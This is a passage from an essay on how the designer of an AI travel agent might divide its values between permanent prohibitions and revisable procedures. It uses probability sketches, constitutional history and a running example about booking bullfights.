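The designer could combine the two, making a few prohibitions permanent and leaving the remaining questions to a revisable procedure. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models takes a similar approach, with firm rules for some high-stakes cases and explanations to guide the models' judgment elsewhere.

A designer can use the ten-question model to decide where to put the prohibitions. On any one question, the procedure has a 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 82% chance of being right. If she cares only about the average, she should fix the answers she is more than 82% sure of and leave the rest to the procedure. If she fears disaster, she might also fix an answer she is less sure of, because it would still hold if the procedure turned out to be unsound. But prohibitions have their own bias. A rule that the agent must never book a bullfight doesn't require it to prevent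 one, and people who think allowing harm is as bad as causing it will see that as a disputed answer too.

An expiry date limits how long a mistake can last. *Well Constituted Constitutions* (University of Illinois, 2007) reports that Thomas Jefferson thought constitutions should expire often because he didn't want the dead to rule the living. He suggested a term of 19 years, which is close to the median lifespan of a constitution. Suppose the firm replaces its procedure every ten years, with the same 0.8 chance of writing a sound one each time. The chance that the procedure is unsound at any given moment is still 20%. But if the attempts are independent, the chance of having an unsound procedure for fifty years in a row falls from 20% to 0.03%, while the chance of having a sound one throughout falls from 80% to 33%.

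Expiry does more good if people can recognise an unsound procedure. If a review catches half of the unsound procedures and wrongly discards a tenth of the sound ones, the chance of having an unsound one afterwards falls from 20% to about 14%. If it discards half of both kinds, the chance stays at 20%. The reviewers therefore need some way to judge procedures, and the procedure under review may have shaped their judgment.

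Requiring a delay can also slow change without preventing it. Maryland's 1776 constitution let the legislature amend it only by voting for the change both before and after an election. The ethics board could require two votes a year apart for any change to its own rules, so that a brief enthusiasm couldn't settle the matter. Another mixture puts detailed answers in the text but makes them easy to amend. *Time Inconsistency and Other Correlates of Constitutional Length* cites Versteeg and Zackin's 2016 argument that such constitutions are a plausible alternative to short, entrenched ones and not just failed attempts at them. In a travel agent, that would mean writing down a weight for bulls that everyone could see and a simple vote could change. This avoids hiding the answer inside a procedure, but it lets whoever wins the next vote decide the answer.

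### Where a procedure becomes an answer

A designer can't always tell procedures from answers, though all these comparisons assume she can. "Every adult has one vote" is a rule for making decisions, but it also settles who gets a say, and it excludes bulls. Empathy appears on lists of meta-values, but it favors some animals over others, because people feel for a bull much more easily than for a tuna. The US Constitution's ban on amending certain clauses before 1808 looked purely procedural, but it helped protect the slave trade for twenty years.

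Procedures and answers overlap because any procedure can be written as a table that gives an answer for every possible body of evidence. A fixed answer is a table with the same entry in every row, so "look up the weight of a bull's pain on this list" is also a procedure. The important difference is how much the entries vary across the evidence the agent might realistically encounter. If the agent takes the weight from surveys, and survey results have stayed at 0.1 for a century and show no sign of changing, then making the survey rule permanent is close to making 0.1 permanent.

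Before making a procedure permanent, the designer can check whether it would also make an answer permanent. She could list discoveries, arguments and changes of opinion that the next fifty years might bring, including some that a vegan expects and some that a bullfighting enthusiast expects, and run the procedure on each. If the agent books the bullfight every time, she should have as much confidence in the procedure as she would need to write "bulls don't count" into the code.
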